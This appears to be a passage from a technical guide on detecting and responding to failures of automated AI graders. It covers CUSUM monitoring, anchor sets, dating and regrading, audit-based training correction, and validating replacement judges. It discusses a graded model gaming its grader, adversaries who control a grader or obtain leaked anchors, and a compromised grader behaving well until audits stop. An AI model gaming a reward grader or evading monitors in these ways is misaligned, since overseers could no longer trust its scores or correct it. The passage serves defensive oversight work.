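The second change, the stricter prompt described earlier, was harder because it lowered most scores and could trigger the main monitor. In half of the runs, the product also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict whether or not the product got worse, because the main monitor's scores are unreliable once the judge has changed.

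| Guard window | Correct on assistant responses | Correct on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The rule did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered those scores more, so the anchor alarm came sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. (Li's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but there were only two conditions of 60 runs.)

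The method fails badly with too few anchors. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rescored only 50 anchors, one after every 20 items, with a window of 50 items. When only the judge had changed, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses and 58 of 60 on summaries. On assistant responses, it correctly identified 40 of 60 real product changes, so if the two causes were equally common, it would be right only 45% of the time when it attributed a change to the product.

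A longer window delays the decision about the product. At one anchor every five items, a window of 300 items provides 60 more anchor scores. A team could avoid most of the wait by rescoring the whole anchor set as soon as the main alarm sounds, though Li did not test this. Language models can score the same item differently each time, so the team would first need to measure how much an unchanged judge's scores vary.

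### Combining anchors with live audits

The audits in the running example don't depend on the grader, so if they show more false accepts, the harm is real whatever the cause. The anchors only help explain the cause. The following table is inferred from what each method can measure and hasn't been tested as a procedure.

| Anchor scores | False accepts in live audits | Likely explanation | Next step |
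|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No failure large enough to detect | Continue both checks |
| Unchanged | Higher | Gaming, harder questions, or a grader change that the anchors miss | Run an earlier version of the grader on recent answers |
| Changed | Unchanged | Drift that has not increased false accepts, such as a stricter grader | Audit some rejected answers |
| Changed | Higher | Drift or compromise, perhaps with gaming as well | Stop using the current version and test an earlier one |

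The second row is the typical pattern for gaming, but it can have other causes. Running a saved earlier version of the grader on the wrong answers that auditors have found can rule out some of these causes. In the running example, 150 audits after the failure contain about 22 false accepts. The earlier version will accept only about nine of them if the grader has become more lenient toward wrong answers in general, but nearly all 22 if the grader has not changed.

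Harder questions can raise the error rate among accepted answers, just as gaming can. To tell the two apart, the operators can give the recent questions to an earlier version of the graded system and audit the answers that the grader accepts. An error rate near 15% suggests that the questions caused the increase, and a rate near 5% suggests that the newer system did.

If a vendor has withdrawn the earlier grader, the operators can have the current version rescore old answers and compare the results with the stored verdicts. Ordinary code should make these comparisons, since language models often blame an honest source.

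### Estimating when the failure began

To know which verdicts to distrust, the operators also need to estimate when the failure began. The usual estimate is just after the CUSUM last stood at zero, as in the earlier ten-audit example. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives this from a running total of the log likelihood ratios without resets. That total is lowest when the CUSUM last stands at zero. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses the same estimate, then calculates the new rate from the observations after that point.

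Reporting a single date for when the problem began can give a false sense of precision. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to calculate a set of plausible start dates after any detector raises an alarm. The method tests each possible date and keeps those that the data do not contradict.

For a 90% set in the running example, with both error rates known, a starting point must meet two conditions. First, the CUSUM just before it must be below about 3.0, or ln 20. A higher value would mean that earlier audits already looked compromised. Second, the running total without resets must never fall 3.0 or more below its value at that point, because such a fall would mean that the grader still looked healthy afterwards. (The exact limit is slightly above 3.0 to allow for the chance of an earlier false alarm.)

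The total falls by 0.051 per audit on average before the failure and rises by 0.070 afterwards. The set therefore contains about 60 audits before the true start and about 40 after it, or a full day of audits. Saha and Ramdas found similar uncertainty in simulations with normally distributed data, where the number of observations in the set was about as large as the average detection delay. When the detector was given the distributions, the set contained about 12 observations and the average delay was 13. When it was given only ranges for the averages before and after the change, both figures rose to as much as 24.

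The 90% coverage guarantee applies only when the alarm is genuine. The paper proves that no set of dates before the alarm can guarantee 90% coverage overall if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A narrow set of dates is therefore not evidence that the grader failed. The method also assumes a sudden change, so it doesn't solve the problem, discussed earlier, of dating gradual gaming.

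*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) notes that the accuracy of the estimated date depends mainly on the size of the change, and that estimates of that size are too high on average because they are made only when chance and the real change together were large enough to cause an alarm. In the running example, with the usual threshold, the error rate since the last zero is always above 9.2% when the alarm sounds, even if the true rate is 7% or the grader is healthy. Fresh audits avoid this bias. If the operators choose 400 answers at random from the suspect period and 15% are wrong, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

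### Rechecking past verdicts

During a delay of 150 audits, the grader accepts 15,000 answers, about 2,250 of them wrong instead of the usual 750. Starting the recheck from the earliest plausible date adds about 60 audits, or 6,000 answers. At 100 a day, auditors would need 210 days to check all 21,000, so an automated grader has to check most of them.

The cause of the failure determines which grader can regrade the answers. If the current version has become lenient, the operators can run the earlier version on the 15,000 answers from after the failure. It would reject about 1,350 of the 2,250 wrong ones and accept the other 900. If the graded system has been gaming an unchanged grader, that grader would accept all 2,250 again, so the operators would first have to find the exploit and write a check for it. In either case, they need to audit a new random sample of the answers that pass regrading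 to estimate how many errors remain.

If the grader's verdicts have been used in training, the safest remedy is to return to a version of the model saved before the problem could plausibly have begun and retrain from there. This can affect many releases. A company that ships a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would release about seven during a delay of a day and a half.

### Correcting training with audits

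Reverting to an earlier version may be enough when a grader has drifted. If an adversary controls the grader, operators also have to remove the adversary's access. Neither step stops the graded system from gaming the grader, because the earlier version has the same flaw that the system exploits. Operators can fix that flaw or change how the system learns from the grader.

Moya and colleagues propose the second option, called projected audit correction. Let *g* be the direction in which training would normally change the model's parameters to increase acceptance. Let *h* be the direction that most increases the probability of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Operators estimate *h* from audits. Simply subtracting *h* from the update could also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both correct and wrong answers.

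The method therefore subtracts only *h*⊥, the part of *h* that is perpendicular to *g*. The update becomes

*g* − *λh*⊥,

where *λ* is the strength of the correction. A step perpendicular to *g* doesn't change the acceptance rate, at least for very small steps. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so any reduction in wrong accepted answers from the correction is matched by an equal increase in correct ones. Wrong accepted answers become rarer overall when

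*λ*|*h*⊥|² > *h* · *g*.

The left side is the effect of the correction, and the right side is ordinary training's pressure toward errors. If *h* points in exactly the same direction as *g*, then *h*⊥ is zero and the correction does nothing.

Moya and colleagues also bound *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, over a period of training. One part of the bound comes from the initial share and shrinks exponentially. The other approaches *D*/(4*λκ*), where *D* is the greatest pressure toward errors and *κ* measures how effectively the audits oppose it. If *D* is 0.4 and *λκ* is 1, this part approaches 10%, and doubling the strength of the correction halves it. Operators can't determine *D* or *κ* from the verdicts, so the bound is more useful for understanding the method than for setting *λ*.

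The guarantee requires a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, and audits that cover every accepted error the model produces. Partial, randomly selected audits can work if the errors they find point training in roughly the same direction as the errors they miss.

In simple simulated tasks, ordinary training made wrong accepted answers more common. Subtracting all of *h* initially reduced both wrong and correct answers, while the projected correction reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones. In the digit task described earlier, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, only two percentage points higher than auditing a quarter of them did.

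Those results came from audits far more frequent than in most deployments. With a 1% audit rate, a training batch of 256 accepted answers contains two or three audits. Even if 15% of accepted answers are wrong, about two thirds of batches would contain no audited error and so would get no correction. Each audited error would count 100 times, which makes the estimate of *h* very noisy. Operators who use the method need to audit much more heavily while training continues.

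### Validating a new version or a replacement

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, provide a procedure for checking a judge before it supplies rewards for training. They tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Choose the judge's question and a confidence threshold, then keep both fixed. The threshold is the lowest at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled items.
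2. Compare the judge with human labels on stored responses and find out which kinds of errors it makes.
3. Train a model on the judge's scores and measure whether the amount of harmful text that the judge confidently passes goes up or down.
4. Have people label responses from the end of training.

After a version update, the team repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old threshold still meets the accuracy requirement. A replacement judge has to pass all four stages.

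Agreement with the previous version is a poor test of a replacement grader, because the replacement may have kept the errors that caused the alarm. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, rescoring all 4,324 stored items cost $0.14 and showed that the two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in each dataset. On one dataset with 267 harmful responses, the old version confidently passed 30 of them and the new version passed 29.

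Lee and colleagues also kept the threshold at 0.93. Choosing it again for the new version would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration items. At 0.93, the new version's confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate.

The training stage revealed a problem that ordinary benchmarks missed. Using Jev's probability as the reward reduced the amount of harmful text that Jev confidently passed in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. Converting Jev's output to a yes-or-no reward raised that amount by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. On a standard benchmark, attacks succeeded against these two models only 16% to 17% of the time, down from 29% before training, so a team relying on that benchmark alone would have approved the yes-or-no reward.

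Harmful text that the grader confidently passes can make up a larger share of the remaining harm even as the amount of it falls. With the probability reward, the share usually rose because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. In the main run, the amount still fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Operators who track only the share could reject a grader that is making the product safer.

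Replacing Jev with another company's judge would not remove all of its errors. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If its errors were independent of Jev's, the first classifier would have missed only about three. In the human review, ten responses that Jev confidently passed were ultimately labeled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. However, the two annotators often disagreed, and they did not both label any of the ten harmful, so the judges and the annotators may all have lacked a clear standard for these cases.

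The study covers one version change and two fairly small models. Of its criteria, only the rule for choosing the threshold was fixed in advance. The order of the checks is sensible, but other operators should set their own pass marks before they see the results.

### Setting a new baseline and restoring trust

A new grader needs its own anchor baseline, because its average gap from the human labels will differ from the old grader's. Before monitoring resumes, the operators should rescore the whole anchor set with the new grader and check the results against the labels, since a grader that is consistently wrong can still have a stable gap.

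The error rate on live answers is harder to settle. It is safer for the operators to keep the old 5% rate as a requirement, and demand evidence that the replacement meets it, than to accept whatever rate they observe in the replacement's first month. If they accepted the first month's rate, a grader that failed from the start would look normal, as it would with Saha and Ramdas's 2026 method for unknown healthy rates.

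*A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), a genetics paper, swaps the two hypotheses after detecting a change and then tests for a return to normal. Applied to a grader, this means that each correct answer after the alarm adds 0.111 to the evidence that the grader has returned to normal, and each error subtracts 1.099.

CUSUM is risky for deciding whether to trust a grader again, because it resets, and a bad grader could keep starting over until it passed by luck. Wald's test has no resets, so if the operators restore trust only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in favour of the grader being healthy, a grader whose error rate is at or above the level they want to rule out has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. The table gives the average number of audits a healthy grader needs to pass.

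| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 59 | Under a day |
| 10% | 180 | 2 days |
| 7% | 880 | 9 days |
| 6% | 3,200 | 32 days |

The operators can restore trust in the grader gradually. It might return to a dashboard after 59 audits, while its return to training could wait until the operators have ruled out 7%. Auditing 1,000 answers a day would shorten the nine days to one.

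Passing the test is not enough if nobody knows why the old grader failed, because an adversary who still has access could behave well until the extra audits stop. Operators should restart the test after each repair, but not simply because the grader is doing badly.

### How the response can go wrong

**Leaked anchors.** Anchors can end up in a new judge's training data, or an adversary may obtain them. The judge could then score the anchors correctly while failing on live work. With no anchor alarm, a team following Li's rule would attribute the failure to the product and might roll back a healthy release. To guard against this, operators can keep a reserve anchor set that no grader scores until an alarm. If a healthy grader accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers in the reserve set and the current grader accepts 25, but results on the regular anchors haven't changed, a leak is a likely explanation.

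**Old anchors.** If the team adopts a new standard for good answers and updates the judge to match, the judge will disagree with the anchors' old labels and the rule will flag the judge as changed. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The team should score the relabelled set with both the old and new judges, because resetting the baseline with only the new judge could hide real drift.

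Operators can miss a small but lasting rise in *q* if they reset the CUSUM after every alarm. Suppose *q* rises to 7%. The CUSUM tuned to 15% takes about 130 days to raise an alarm. Operators then check 100 answers, find about seven errors, decide that this is close enough to normal, and reset the CUSUM. This could happen nearly three times a year, while the grader accepts an extra 73,000 wrong answers.

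A record of past alarms would reveal the problem. With independent audits and a true rate of 5%, this monitor raises a false alarm about once in 30 years. An alarm after 130 days is about 30 times as probable at a rate of 7% as at 5%, and two such alarms in a row are about 1,000 times as probable. Repeated alarms could also mean that the monitor's model of a healthy grader is wrong, perhaps because errors come in clusters. Operators need to fix something in either case, so they should investigate a second alarm more thoroughly than the first.

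When there are few anchors, the absence of an anchor alarm is weak evidence that the grader has not changed. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, Li's monitor missed the real version change in 56 of 60 runs on each dataset. Before ruling out a change, operators should work out how large a change their anchors could have detected by then.
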